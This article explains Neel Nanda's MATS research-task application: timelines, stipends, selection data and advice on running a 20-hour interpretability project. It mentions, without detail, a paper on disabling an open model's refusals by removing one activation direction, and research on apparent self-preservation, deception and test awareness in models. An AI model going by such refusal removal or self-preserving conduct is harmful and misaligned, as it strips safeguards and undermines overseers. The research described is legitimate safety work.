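# Neel Nanda's MATS application and its time-limited research task

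## What the application leads to and how it has changed since 2022

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He also supervises newcomers to the field through MATS, a research training programme in AI alignment, security and governance. Most MATS mentors choose participants from written answers, tests and interviews, but Nanda relies mainly on a research task. Candidates spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choosing and send him a write-up of what they learned. The best candidates do five weeks of paid online work, and about a quarter of them then spend 12 weeks writing papers under his supervision.

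Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and how this produces the network's behaviour. Training produces a very large collection of numbers, not a readable program, and the field's working assumption is that these numbers implement algorithms people can recover. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, Nanda describes a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. He found that it represented each number as a rotation around a circle and added two numbers by combining their rotations, which handled the wrap-around automatically. Nanda has since grown pessimistic about reverse-engineering large models this completely, and the problems he now suggests to applicants are more practical.

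MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and the programme was first called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It pairs participants with mentors from AI companies, universities and non-profits. Each mentor or team of mentors leads a group called a stream. MATS counts 631 alumni and says that three quarters of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. According to his page on the MATS site, Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 participants, so his stream accounts for roughly a tenth of the total.

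The instructions for Nanda's stream are in a public Google doc, the application doc. In August 2025 it had seven tabs: key details, a short FAQ, task details, advice on producing a good application in 20 hours, a description of a good application, a list of recommended research problems, and a longer FAQ. Nanda copied the first two into the round's announcement and left the rest in the doc, along with a summary of changes for people who had applied before.

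### From the task to a paper

The listing *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* describes three stages for the August 2025 round: a task of 12 to 20 hours with a write-up and an executive summary, an online phase for about 32 people, and an in-person phase for about eight. The write-up was due on 29 August, and Nanda promised decisions by 16 September.

The exploration phase ran from 29 September to 31 October. The first three weeks were part-time preparation, and participants could choose to read papers, go to talks, learn tools, or try small research projects with one another for a few days. Nanda warned candidates that this period was unstructured and that one mentor could not do much for each of thirty people. Most of the events were between 5 and 8 in the evening, UK time, which is inconvenient for people in Asia. The last two weeks were a full-time research sprint in pairs, which largely determined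 who advanced.

Nanda scheduled the second round of decisions for 6 November. About eight people then moved to Berkeley for the research phase, which ran from 5 January to 27 March 2026. They worked in pairs, and each pair wrote a paper. Each pair met with Nanda for an hour and a half a week and got some support over Slack. With four pairs, he has six hours of meetings a week on top of a full-time job, which partly explains why the number of participants stays near eight. Many participants add an optional extension of three to twelve months to finish the paper or write a second one.

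There are eight places for the 32 people admitted to the exploration phase, so one in four goes on. The odds for a new applicant are lower, because that rate leaves out everyone whose write-up Nanda turned down in September, but these figures don't show how much lower. People who do well in the sprint but miss a place have at least one other option. Arthur Conmy, a former participant who now works for Nanda at Google DeepMind and has his own MATS stream, says in MATS's *Summer 2026* that he will interview people from the sprint whom Nanda does not take.

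Participants receive a stipend in both phases. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists $14,400 for the 12-week main programme, or $30 an hour, plus travel, housing and weekday meals. The money comes from AI Safety Support, a separate non-profit. For the five online weeks, the same page lists $4,200 for people who also do the main programme and $4,800 for those who do not. The lower sum matches the $30 rate exactly if the three part-time weeks count as 20 hours each. The higher sum is the flat amount that Nanda's trainees received two years earlier and may be out of date. MATS has since raised the main programme's stipend, offering $19,200 for the same number of weeks in winter 2027.

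Nanda reported in August 2025 that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. Seven former participants in the research phase were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. One of the better-known papers showed that anyone with access to an open model's weights can cheaply disable its refusals by removing a single direction from its internal activity. By his account, nearly all recent participants had a co-first-author conference paper, though many of the 30 papers were too recent to have finished peer review.

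Applicants do not need a research record. Five of the eight people in the summer 2025 research phase had done little interpretability before. The 33 participants in Nanda's four most recent cohorts included nine current or recent PhD students in machine learning, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. Nanda made these counts himself, and he had selected the participants twice, first by the task and then by the sprint. Candidates can learn from the counts where successful applicants end up, but much less about how far the programme helped them get there.

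### An earlier deadline and a different kind of selection

Nanda's applications close before those for other MATS streams because five weeks of online work and two rounds of decisions have to fit in before the research phase starts. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gives this as the reason for the early opening. In winter 2023-24, MATS set a deadline of 10 November for Nanda and 17 November for most other mentors, but the gap has been longer than a week since then. For summer 2025, Nanda's deadline was 28 February, while other streams took applications until 18 April. For winter 2026, Nanda's deadline was 29 August and the others' was 2 October. For summer 2026, Nanda's was 23 December, and MATS announced 18 January for the other streams. Applicants who wait for the general call will usually find that Nanda's stream has closed or is about to close.

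The general MATS application process has also changed a lot. Until the winter 2026 programme, mentors ran their own selection, and MATS told applicants that coding screens, interviews and other tests varied by stream. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant in the summer 2024 round describes answering written questions for 13 mentors and receiving interview invitations from 12. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Five mentors made offers, and the process took the applicant 31 hours, which they thought unusually long. Nanda commented that none of this applied to his stream, which is "heavily based on a work task and doesn't have interviews".

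For summer 2026 MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. An unsigned analysis of that selection, *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, gives about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers, or one offer for every 18 people. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar. In the empirical track, which covers most experimental work on AI models, each remaining applicant then got a composite score from rubrics that a language model also graded:

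composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was in turn a weighted sum of machine learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20). The research term was also multiplied by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, with lower values for applicants whose experience was further from the streams in question. Roughly the top 600 applicants could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. The analysis excludes Nanda because of his "separate selection process".

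A score of this kind depends on what applicants have already done and how they present it, whereas Nanda's task requires them to do some research as part of the application. He defends the effort this takes as the fairest way he has found to spot people who do not look good on paper, but concedes that his judgement of their potential remains very noisy. The general MATS process has since become somewhat more like his. For winter 2027, MATS put applicants to the empirical track through standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours, before mentors saw them. Mentors could still add their own interviews and work tests.

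### The rounds since 2022

Nanda used a time-limited research task to choose people before he had a MATS stream. By August 2022 he had left Anthropic, where he had worked on language model interpretability under Chris Olah, and was doing independent research. He advertised for a research assistant at $50 an hour, full time and remote, for two or three months. To choose among the candidates, he used a paid work trial in which each picked a concrete research idea and tried to make progress on it. The trial took 10 hours a week for two weeks, and its total of 20 hours equals the ceiling on the later task. The rest of the arrangement was far more modest than the later stream. He expected to take on one person or nobody, he had never had an intern, and he told candidates that by default he would not expect the work to end in conference papers.

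His mentoring at SERI MATS began soon afterwards. According to The Inside View's interview, *A Toy Model of Universality*, a paper released in February 2023, came out of the programme. SERI MATS then named him among 15 mentors for summer 2023. At that point the whole cohort, not just Nanda's participants, went through a preliminary phase. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* describes it as remote training with an alignment course, a discussion group and reading that mentors assigned. One of Nanda's participants recalls in *SERI MATS* that it lasted a month.

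Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who reviewed the winter 2023-24 programme for MATS, report that weekly strategy discussions during the research phase replaced the training phase for everyone except Nanda's group. His group kept the training phase, with live research sessions, reading groups and a lot of pair programming before the two-week sprint, because the sprint had become his main basis for choosing who would continue. The exploration phase is thus a part of the older MATS programme that Nanda kept and turned into a test. MATS was short of money that winter, so 24 of the trainees received $4,800 and 15 others took part without a stipend. That makes 39 people, although Nanda had accepted only 30. The other nine probably audited the phase with no chance of continuing.

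Fewer sources cover the later rounds. When MATS opened its general call for winter 2024-25 on 11 September 2024, it noted that Nanda's applications had already closed. For the summer 2025 round, Nanda (2025), in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, gave a deadline of 28 February and a list of problems that put less emphasis on sparse autoencoders, his main interest in earlier rounds. In the table below, an empty cell means that no source gives the figure.

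| Round | Deadline for Nanda's stream | Task length | Stages | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research assistant trial, 2022 (outside MATS) | 27 August 2022 | 10 hours a week for two weeks | Paid trial, then a job of two to three months | Nanda |
| Summer 2023 (SERI MATS) | 7 May 2023 | | Training phase (19 completed it), research phase (9) | SERI MATS; MATS |
| Winter 2023-24 | 10 November 2023 | | Training phase (30 admitted), research phase (10) | MATS; Rocket and colleagues |
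| Summer 2024 | | | Work task, no interviews | *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* |
| Winter 2024-25 | Before the general call of September 2024 | | | MATS |
| Summer 2025 | 28 February 2025 | | Exploration phase, research phase (8) | Nanda |
| Winter 2026 | 29 August 2025, perhaps extended to 12 September | About 12 hours, at most 20 | Exploration phase (about 32), research phase (about 8) | MATS; *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* |
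| Summer 2026 | 23 December 2025 | | Exploration phase (about 32), research phase (about 8) | Ha |

The research phase has stayed at eight to ten people, while the group competing for it has grown from 19 to about 32. So the share who go on to it has fallen from nearly half in summer 2023 to a third the following winter and a quarter now.

MATS and the listing both give 29 August as the application deadline for the winter 2026 round, but later publicity for a podcast interview with Nanda gave 12 September. The deadline was most likely extended by two weeks, although no announcement confirms this. If so, Nanda had only four days between the new deadline and the date on which he had promised decisions, so that date may have been pushed back too.

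### Where the stream stands in December 2026

The last round with a known deadline had applications due on 23 December 2025. Its exploration phase was scheduled to run from 2 February to 6 March 2026, and its research phase from 1 June to 21 August.

In 2026 MATS moved to three programmes a year and added its first autumn cohort, from 28 September to 4 December. The winter 2027 programme starts on 19 January, and general applications for it closed on 6 September.

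No source establishes whether Nanda issued a separate task and application doc for either of these programmes. His page on the MATS site has a present-tense description of the stream, a statement that he is excited to take on more people, and a line about the streams of the Winter 2027 cohort. The same line is on MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, so it looks like standard text for every mentor and is weak evidence that Nanda is taking part. The winter 2027 admissions instructions mention no separate task for his stream. In July 2025 the application page opened with his deadline, but there is no reason to keep such a notice up once a round has closed.

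Applications for Nanda's last two summer rounds closed on 28 February 2025 and 23 December 2025. If he runs a summer 2027 round on a similar schedule, the deadline would fall between late December 2026 and the end of February 2027, and he may already have published the call for applications.

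## How to do the research task in 12 to 20 hours

The fullest public version of the rules dates from the August 2025 round. Experiments and the main write-up both count towards the 20-hour limit. The executive summary has its own allowance of up to two hours, so a candidate can spend up to 22 hours in total. General learning beforehand doesn't count, however long it takes. It can be unclear whether something is general learning or work on the problem (reading the one paper that a project extends could count as either), so candidates should check the task details in the current application doc before they start the clock.

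Candidates could also submit interpretability work they had already done, but Nanda held it to a higher standard, presumably because it could have taken months. Ha gives no task length for the next round, so these numbers may not apply to later rounds.

### Preparation and AI tools

Time spent learning doesn't count toward the 20 hours, so it makes sense to learn the tools first. Before starting the project, a candidate should be able to rent a graphics processor, load an open model, record its internal activity and plot the result. Nanda's general advice to newcomers, from September 2025, is to spend at most a month on such basics and to mix reading with coding from the start. An older description of his stream, in MATS's *AI Interpretability*, includes a similar warning that beginners tend to read papers and think when they should be running experiments.

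Nanda strongly recommended using language models for coding, writing and anything else, because he wanted to find out how well a candidate would do as a researcher, and a researcher would have these tools. The candidate remains responsible for the quality of the code and the prose, and Nanda rejects write-ups that read like "LLM slop". Under its much stricter general policy for the winter 2027 round, MATS barred applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular work test or form allowed it, and warned that it might disqualify people who did. A candidate should not assume that Nanda's permission for his own task extends to other forms.

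In August 2025 he recommended the code editor Cursor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a file of about 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) containing papers, tutorials and library code to paste into the model's context. He expected this advice to date quickly, and the choice of model has. His working habits have aged better. Language models tend to flatter, so he presents his own draft as someone else's and asks for harsh criticism. He also suggests asking one model to check another's answer. If a model wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand before relying on the result, because a bug can produce a convincing graph.

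### Choosing a problem

Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides research into four phases. In ideation, researchers choose a problem. In exploration, they gather information, often before they have a definite hypothesis. Understanding starts once they have a hypothesis to test. In distillation, they turn the findings into a few well-supported claims that others can follow. Researchers often move back a phase when an experiment turns out to make no sense.

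Ideation is the hardest of these for a newcomer, because good ideas depend on research taste: judgement about which problems to choose, which experiments to run and when to stop. Nanda advises candidates to rely on someone else's taste, either by taking a question from his list or by reproducing a published result and extending it to a new model or a new kind of prompt. In February 2025 he noted that the most interesting behaviour tends to appear in the largest models, but advised people without experience of running them to avoid them. Getting such a model to load can easily take a quarter of the available time.

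His list has changed a good deal. Before 2025 he favoured sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many parts, few of them active at once, in the hope that each part has a readable meaning. In February 2025 he put reasoning models first instead. These models write a long chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem, before they answer. So little was known about them that he was happy to receive careful experiments that didn't involve studying the model's internals.

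The February list also included "model diffing", which compares a model before and after fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose). Some of the suggested methods were simple, such as finding the words on which the two models' predictions differ most, or swapping parts of one model into the other to locate the change. Another group of problems concerned practical uses. For these, Nanda wanted candidates to choose a task that could be defined without mentioning interpretability, and to beat the ordinary methods at it in a reasonably fair comparison. He thought success would be strong evidence that they had learned something real.

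In August 2025 he grouped his interests into two areas, "model biology" and applied interpretability. Model biology is the study of high-level properties of a model's behaviour, such as why it took an apparently deceptive action, without trying to reverse-engineer every step. Applied interpretability means using knowledge of a model's internals to do something useful, and rigorously testing whether it works. He still accepted basic science but set a higher bar for it. A month later he advised newcomers against studying small networks trained on arithmetic, although he had become known for such work himself.

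At the start of December 2025, three weeks before the next deadline, Nanda published two posts on what he calls a pragmatic approach. He summarised them the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team now starts from a problem in AI safety and looks for a proxy task, which stands in for the problem and can be measured on today's models. The possible subjects MATS lists include detecting deception and stopping models from realising they are being tested. MATS also says the method can be as simple as reading a chain of thought and carefully changing it.

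Candidates who learned the field from its best-known papers may pick problems that Nanda has lost interest in. He accepts any problem that lets a candidate show research skill, but he is more excited by work close to his current interests, so the newest list is the best one to read.

### Why the obvious method comes first

In every recent round, Nanda has told candidates to try simple methods before sophisticated ones, partly because of his own experience. In July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called really simple and really boring. A probe is a small classifier that detects some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. In his February list he noted that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods at this kind of detection and at making models forget a subject.

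A complicated method can also seem to work for the wrong reason. Nanda's example is a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Its inventors thought it worked by adding a meaningful direction to the model's internal activity, but later researchers found that a random direction did just as well, as long as it was large enough to break the model.

The time limit strengthens the case for simple methods, because each extra part of a method can fail and a candidate with 20 hours has little time to recover from failures. A simple method also gives an early result, which serves as a baseline if the candidate then tries something more elaborate. Sometimes the simple method is enough. A project Nanda supervised on apparent self-preservation in advanced models began with reading the models' reasoning and varying the prompts, and this was enough to explain the behaviour.

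### Exploring, testing and writing up

Many beginners get stuck early, and Nanda thinks this is because they don't realize they are still in the exploration phase and believe they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next step. "What changes in a language model during chat training?" is a good question to explore, but no single experiment answers it. An example of a hypothesis is that the model stores a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn. A candidate can say in advance what evidence would count against that claim.

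During exploration, the aim is to learn as much as possible per hour. Nanda recommends running many quick experiments, plotting the same data in several ways and keeping a running document of the most interesting results. He suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and says it is fine to change the problem after two or three dead ends. Three dead ends at two hours each would take six of the maximum 20 hours, so a candidate probably has time to change problems once.

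To test a hypothesis, the candidate switches to looking for ways the result could be wrong, such as a bug, a weak baseline or another explanation that predicts the same data. Nanda's ideal experiment is one for which several plausible explanations predict different results. To find one, he imagines a hypothesis is true, works out what else would follow, and looks for a consequence he can check.

Nanda doesn't say how many hours to spend on each phase. In his experience, researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what to do, which would be more than ten hours of a 20-hour task. He also thinks people start writing too late. A draft often shows that an experiment is missing, which is only useful to know if there is still time to run it.

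### An illustration: cutting a chain of thought

One question in the February 2025 list was whether a reasoning model gives the same output if you keep the first K lines of its chain of thought and have it regenerate the rest. A related question was whether a model that solves a hard maths problem makes steady progress, or whether each line is just another chance to find the key idea. The following invented plan shows how a candidate could study both.

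The candidate takes a small open reasoning model and 50 maths problems, and records one correct solution to each. Every chain of thought is then cut at five points, keeping 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its lines. From each cut the model writes ten new continuations, which makes 50 × 5 × 10 = 2,500 runs. If a run averages 3,000 new tokens, that comes to 7.5 million tokens, or about 25 minutes on a machine that produces 5,000 a second. The measure for each problem and cut is:

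agreement = continuations that reach the original answer ÷ 10

The 0% cut keeps nothing, so it gives the model's ordinary success rate as a baseline. If the model nearly always succeeds from scratch, agreement has no room to rise, and Nanda warned that the standard school-level maths sets might be too easy. A short pilot can find problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The problems should also depend on an idea. If a problem is merely long, agreement will rise steadily anyway, because each finished step removes one chance of a mistake.

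With made-up numbers, the two possibilities would look like this for a single problem:

| Share of the chain kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady progress | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Sudden lucky idea | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The candidate has to plot each problem separately, because if all 50 problems have one sudden jump, but at different places, their average will rise smoothly and look like steady progress. Ten continuations are also rather few. At a true agreement of 0.5 the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 0.16, so chance will often produce a step of 0.4 in a steady climb. A step of 0.8 would be hard to explain by chance. A sensible next move is to choose a few problems with large steps and run 50 or 100 more continuations on either side of each step.

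Some technical mistakes could ruin the experiment without producing an error message. The model has to sample with some randomness, or the ten continuations will be nearly identical. The retained text has to go back in exactly the format the model uses for its reasoning. Cuts should fall at the ends of lines, because small features of the text can matter. Merck (2025), in *NEMI 2025 Notes*, reports from a similar study that chains of thought depended strongly on punctuation and certain expressions.

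The biggest threat to the result is that the retained text may already contain the answer. Reasoning models often state an answer early and then spend the rest of the text checking it. If the 60% cut comes just after "so the total is 418", ten matching continuations may show only that the model can copy. The candidate can search for the first appearance of the answer and analyse the cuts before and after it separately. This is easier for problems with distinctive answers, since a number like 2 appears in almost any calculation, often before the model has reached the answer.

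A text search for the answer, 418, misses reasoning that implies it without stating it, such as "so we need 22 × 19". To catch these cases, the candidate can end the reasoning at the cut and make the model answer immediately. If the answer is correct, the model didn't need the rest of the chain to find it. The candidate can also change 418 to 428 in the retained text. Continuations that end in 428 suggest that the model copied the number, while those that end in 418 suggest that it worked the answer out again.

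A possible budget for the whole project is:

| Phase | Hours | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideation | 1 | Search for earlier work, write down what each explanation predicts |
| Exploration | 5 | Get the model running, read 20 chains of thought, run the pilot |
| Understanding | 7 | Run the 2,500 continuations, the controls and the extra samples |
| Distillation | 4 | Make the final plots and write up |
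| Reserve | 3 | Fix bugs, run the experiment that the draft shows to be missing |

The executive summary takes up to two further hours.

The search for earlier work would now turn up *Thought Anchors*, a closely related project that Bogdan, Macar and colleagues published in June 2025. Bogdan and Macar were MATS participants working with Nanda and Conmy. The team samples replacements for a single sentence, keeps those that differ in meaning, and lets the model continue from each. This measures how much that sentence matters, whereas a simple cut finds only the stretch of text in which the answer becomes likely. A candidate today would need to add something to this work, for example by applying the method to a kind of reasoning the team did not study.

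### A real submission

Few applicants publish the projects they sent to Nanda, and fewer publish ones that did not work. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (Boris the Brave, 2025) describes three projects from a sabbatical, and a commenter mentions that one was a submission to Nanda's stream. It was almost certainly the first, on how language models multiply, because its code is in a repository named "llm-addition-takehome". The dates also fit. The post is dated 19 June 2025, and the same commenter described the multiplication work as four months old, which is consistent with the deadline of 28 February.

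The project extended *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), a paper from the same month. The paper reports that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a helix. As the number increases, the model's internal activity grows along one direction and moves around several circles at different rates, so each circle represents the number as an angle. The models appear to add by combining these angles, much as Nanda's small network did in modular addition. Boris the Brave asked whether they multiply the same way after taking logarithms, since log(a × b) = log a + log b.

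Boris the Brave adapted the paper's code, which examined activity in the early layers for the numbers 1 to 360. The original analysis found the circles with a Fourier transform, which suits evenly spaced whole numbers but not their logarithms. He replaced it with principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the main directions of variation in data. This produced a direction that tracked the logarithm of the number, which he regarded as fairly strong evidence that the direction exists.

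The experiments did not support the rest of the hypothesis. Removing parts of the representation to test whether the model relied on them had no significant effect, and there was no sign of circles for the logarithm. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may hold the same information in more than one place. But the addition trick depends on the circles, so without them the hypothesis had little support. The logarithm direction may only track rough size, since a number and its logarithm rise together.

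Boris the Brave concluded that models probably do not multiply the way they add, and gave some reasons why the idea had been unlikely from the start. Networks of this type cannot easily compute logarithms and exponentials. Products also quickly grow too large for a method that processes numbers one token at a time. And circles are useful for ordinary numbers in ways they are not for logarithms, such as tracking the last digit.

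The problem suited a 20-hour project because the paper was new, its code was available and the hypothesis made a definite prediction that could fail. But it was closer to the reverse-engineering that Nanda was moving away from than to the reasoning models at the top of his list that month. The post does not include his assessment of it. Boris the Brave had joined MATS by June, but to work with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

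## How submissions are judged

Nanda's ideal application is one that "teaches me something new", even if it is something small. In August 2025 he described this as an application in which the candidate identifies a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes up the evidence and analysis clearly.

### The criteria

The most detailed public criteria are in an older list from Nanda, which was on MATS's interpretability page in November 2024 with advice on how applicants could show each quality. He was interested both in candidates who were reasonably good at everything and in those who were outstanding at one thing.

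The first item was empirical truth-seeking, which means forming true beliefs about a model by running experiments and working out what the results imply. In a good write-up, the candidate says what they believe, how sure they are, and which result persuaded them. Scepticism is closely related and concerns the ways researchers fool themselves. Candidates show it by frankly discussing limitations and other explanations, and best of all by running an experiment that could have ruled out their favourite explanation.

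Practicality is a willingness to write code and play with models, and candidates show it by running a number of experiments that turn up something interesting. Agency and creativity cover thinking of experiments and getting unstuck. Nanda looks for an experiment that he hadn't thought of and thinks is a good idea. Intuitive reasoning is a sense of what models can do and how they might do it. Candidates can show it by explaining what they expected before an experiment and why, though Nanda was also happy with people who tried a lot of things and made sense of them afterwards.

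Nanda gave enthusiasm and curiosity little weight, because they are easy to fake and hard to judge from an application. These traits might still show when a candidate investigates an odd result instead of ignoring it. Clear presentation means that a reader can tell what the candidate measured and what it implies. The last criterion, shared research taste, shows mostly in the choice of question. Nanda wanted people excited by the same questions as he was. He called this criterion fuzzy, advised candidates not to optimise for it, and said he mentioned it only to be transparent.

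The list from August 2025 is shorter: clear writing, good taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. Technical skill is the only new item. In 2024, coding was part of practicality, which was more about willingness than ability. Practicality has become pragmatism, which Nanda doesn't define in the list. Judging by his other advice, it includes choosing the simplest method that will answer the question.

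The taste criterion has changed most. In 2024 it meant agreeing with Nanda about what is exciting. In 2025 he explained it as choosing interesting problems and making good decisions, which is a skill, though agreeing with him still helps. The newer list leaves out creativity, intuition and enthusiasm. The first two probably count towards taste now, because it is hard to make good decisions about experiments without them. But the newer list is a single sentence in an FAQ, with a fuller explanation elsewhere in the application doc, so the omissions are weak evidence that Nanda stopped caring about any of these qualities.

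### Why a small claim beats a bold one

In the 2024 criteria, Nanda wrote that a small, rigorous claim is much better than a fascinating one made with wild overconfidence. One reason is that impressive results are easy to get by accident in interpretability. A candidate who tries 30 things in 20 hours will probably find something that looks striking by luck. In his advice on writing papers, Nanda suggests distrusting exploratory results unless p is below 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce a result that strong less than once in a thousand tries. He cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of findings with p at or below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those with p between 0.005 and 0.05.

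The other reason is that Nanda has little time with each pair of participants, so he depends on their own accounts of what they found. An applicant who oversells a 20-hour project will probably also oversell a 12-week one.

The following two executive summaries are invented, and so is the result they describe. It comes from the experiment with a cut chain of thought. The first summary overclaims:

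> Reasoning models solve maths problems through sudden insight. I cut a model's chain of thought at five points in each of 50 problems and had it continue from each cut, for 2,500 continuations in total. Given the first 80% of the text, the model reached its original answer 94% of the time. In most problems agreement rose in a single jump, which marks when the model understands the solution. Developers could use these jumps to catch a model as it forms a dangerous plan.

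The second summary describes the same project:

> I tested whether a small reasoning model's chance of solving a maths problem rises steadily or all at once as it works. I cut one correct solution to each of 50 problems at five points and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. It reached the original answer 36% of the time with none of the text and 94% of the time with 80% of it. In 31 problems, that rate rose by at least 50 percentage points between two neighbouring cuts, and in 27 of them the jump held up when I ran 50 more continuations from each side. A jump could mean that the text up to the later cut already contained the answer, so I made the model answer immediately from that cut. It was usually right in 18 of the 27 problems, so only the other 9 are good evidence that the model had found a useful idea and still had work to do. I think this happens in some problems, but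 I can't say how often. I used one model and one solution per problem, and my cuts are far enough apart that a quick, steady climb would look like a jump.

The 94% figure means little in the first summary because a reader can't tell how often the model succeeds with no help. The second summary gives the baseline of 36%. It also reports that four of the jumps shrank with more data, which is normal when a researcher picks out the largest steps from noisy measurements. Its claim covers nine problems instead of "most problems", but Nanda would learn more from it, because he would know that two thirds of the jumps that held up have a dull possible explanation and that anyone repeating the experiment needs to check for it. The second summary also omits the sentence about dangerous plans, since the experiment tested nothing related to them.

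If the check had accounted for all 27 jumps, the result would have been negative, but the application could still have been good. Nanda values negative results for promising hypotheses and careful failures to replicate popular papers, because they change what a reader should believe. But he notes that projects also fail through incompetence or bad luck, so a failure is hard to interpret without evidence that the researcher was competent.

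Candidates can provide that evidence by showing that their method finds an effect where one is known to exist. For example, a candidate repeating Boris the Brave's search for circles in the logarithms of numbers could first try the same technique on ordinary numbers, where circles are known to exist. If the technique finds circles there but not for logarithms, a bug or an insensitive method is a much less likely explanation for the negative result.

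### How submissions fail

Nanda warns against each of the failures below in his instructions or his general research advice, but no source says how common each is among submissions.

| Failure | How it shows in the write-up |
| --- | --- |
| Reading without experiments | Long summaries of papers and plans for future work, with few or no plots of the candidate's own |
| No baseline | A score with nothing to compare it to, such as the 94% above |
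| An elaborate method where a simple one would do | The candidate trains a sparse autoencoder to detect something and never tries a probe, or never tries asking the model |
| A rushed write-up | Unlabelled axes, experiments in the order they happened, a main finding that the reader has to dig for |
| Unchecked AI-written text | Smooth general statements, conclusions that the plots don't support, descriptions that don't match the code |

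Unchecked AI-written text is the only one of these for which Nanda promises rejection.

*B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* (2026) gives figures on AI-written text in the general MATS process. It is part of the unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 selection, which is on a separate website but almost certainly comes from someone working with MATS, since it calls MATS's score "our composite" and uses internal application records. The detection program Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of 2,104 applicants. For one question that nearly everyone answered, mentors went on to rank 5.1% of the applicants whose answer Pangram flagged and 9.7% of those whose answer it judged to be human. The flagged applications may have been weaker in other ways, and such programs sometimes flag people who used AI only to correct their English.

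### What the task measures

Nanda describes the task as a fairly realistic simulation of research. Candidates have to choose a question, run experiments, notice when something has gone wrong and explain what they found. A CV is only indirect evidence that they can do these things. Five people in his summer 2025 research phase were new to interpretability, which is some evidence that the task also finds people who don't look good on paper. But they may have had other strong credentials, since a PhD student from another part of machine learning would count as a newcomer.

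Better evidence comes from summer 2026, when 23 of Nanda's trainees were also in the general MATS pool. According to *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026), 14 of the 23 fell below the bar on MATS's composite score. So Nanda's process selects many people whom a more conventional one would reject.

It is harder to say whether Nanda is right about those 14 people. Mentors ranked eight of them, and none of the 892 other empirical-track applicants who fell below the bar and got no special exemption. But *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) reports that these rankings came mostly through Nanda's own process, so they mainly show that he liked people he had already chosen.

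No published data compare Nanda's assessments of write-ups with how people later did as researchers. Mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 participants when the unsigned analysis came out in May. The analysis does cover other tests, with discouraging results. MATS had used a coding test called CodeSignal for several cohorts. The overview, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), reports that a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among those admitted, scores barely correlated with mentors' ratings of their work. This may be partly because nearly everyone admitted had a good score, so the scores varied little.

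A test of research taste, which asked applicants to evaluate an imaginary research direction, is closer to what Nanda wants to measure. In *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026), mentors ranked 47% of the people in the top tier and 12% of those in the bottom tier. The scores were almost unrelated to the composite, so the test measures something the rest of the application misses. But rankings only show whom mentors wanted, and the mentors seem to have known the test results when they chose.

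MATS's composite also failed to predict performance on a five-hour take-home test for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together. *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.05 among 87 people, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had passed several rounds of selection, so the relationship among all applicants is probably stronger. Still, the result fits Nanda's view that watching people work teaches you something their records can't, though it doesn't show that this helps predict how good they will be at research.

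Nanda calls his assessments "super noisy". He sees one short project from each person, and a good researcher can pick a question that turns out to be a dead end. Selection from ordinary application materials is noisy too. In *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), such materials explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. These figures are probably too high, because a model with several features and only 55 to 67 people will fit some of the variation by chance. Nanda's two-week sprint gives him a second, longer look at the people he admits, which should correct some of his mistakes, but it doesn't help good candidates whose write-ups he rejected.

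Judging submissions partly on whether they share Nanda's taste can count against good work. A careful project on a subject that bores him may lose to a slightly weaker one on a subject he likes. This is easier to defend when a mentor is choosing people to supervise than it would be in an exam, because he has to help with the papers, and his main contribution is his judgement about which problems and experiments are worthwhile. He also publishes a list of problems, which lets people with no contacts in the field learn his taste.

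People with little free time are at a disadvantage. The task takes longer than the general application and coding test that MATS asks of empirical applicants, and a person with a full-time job or children may have to spread it over several weeks. The 20-hour limit partly reduces this disadvantage, because people with more time can't do a bigger project. But preparation time is unlimited, so a student with a free summer can arrive knowing the tools and the literature. The limit also relies on candidates' honesty, because they work unsupervised.

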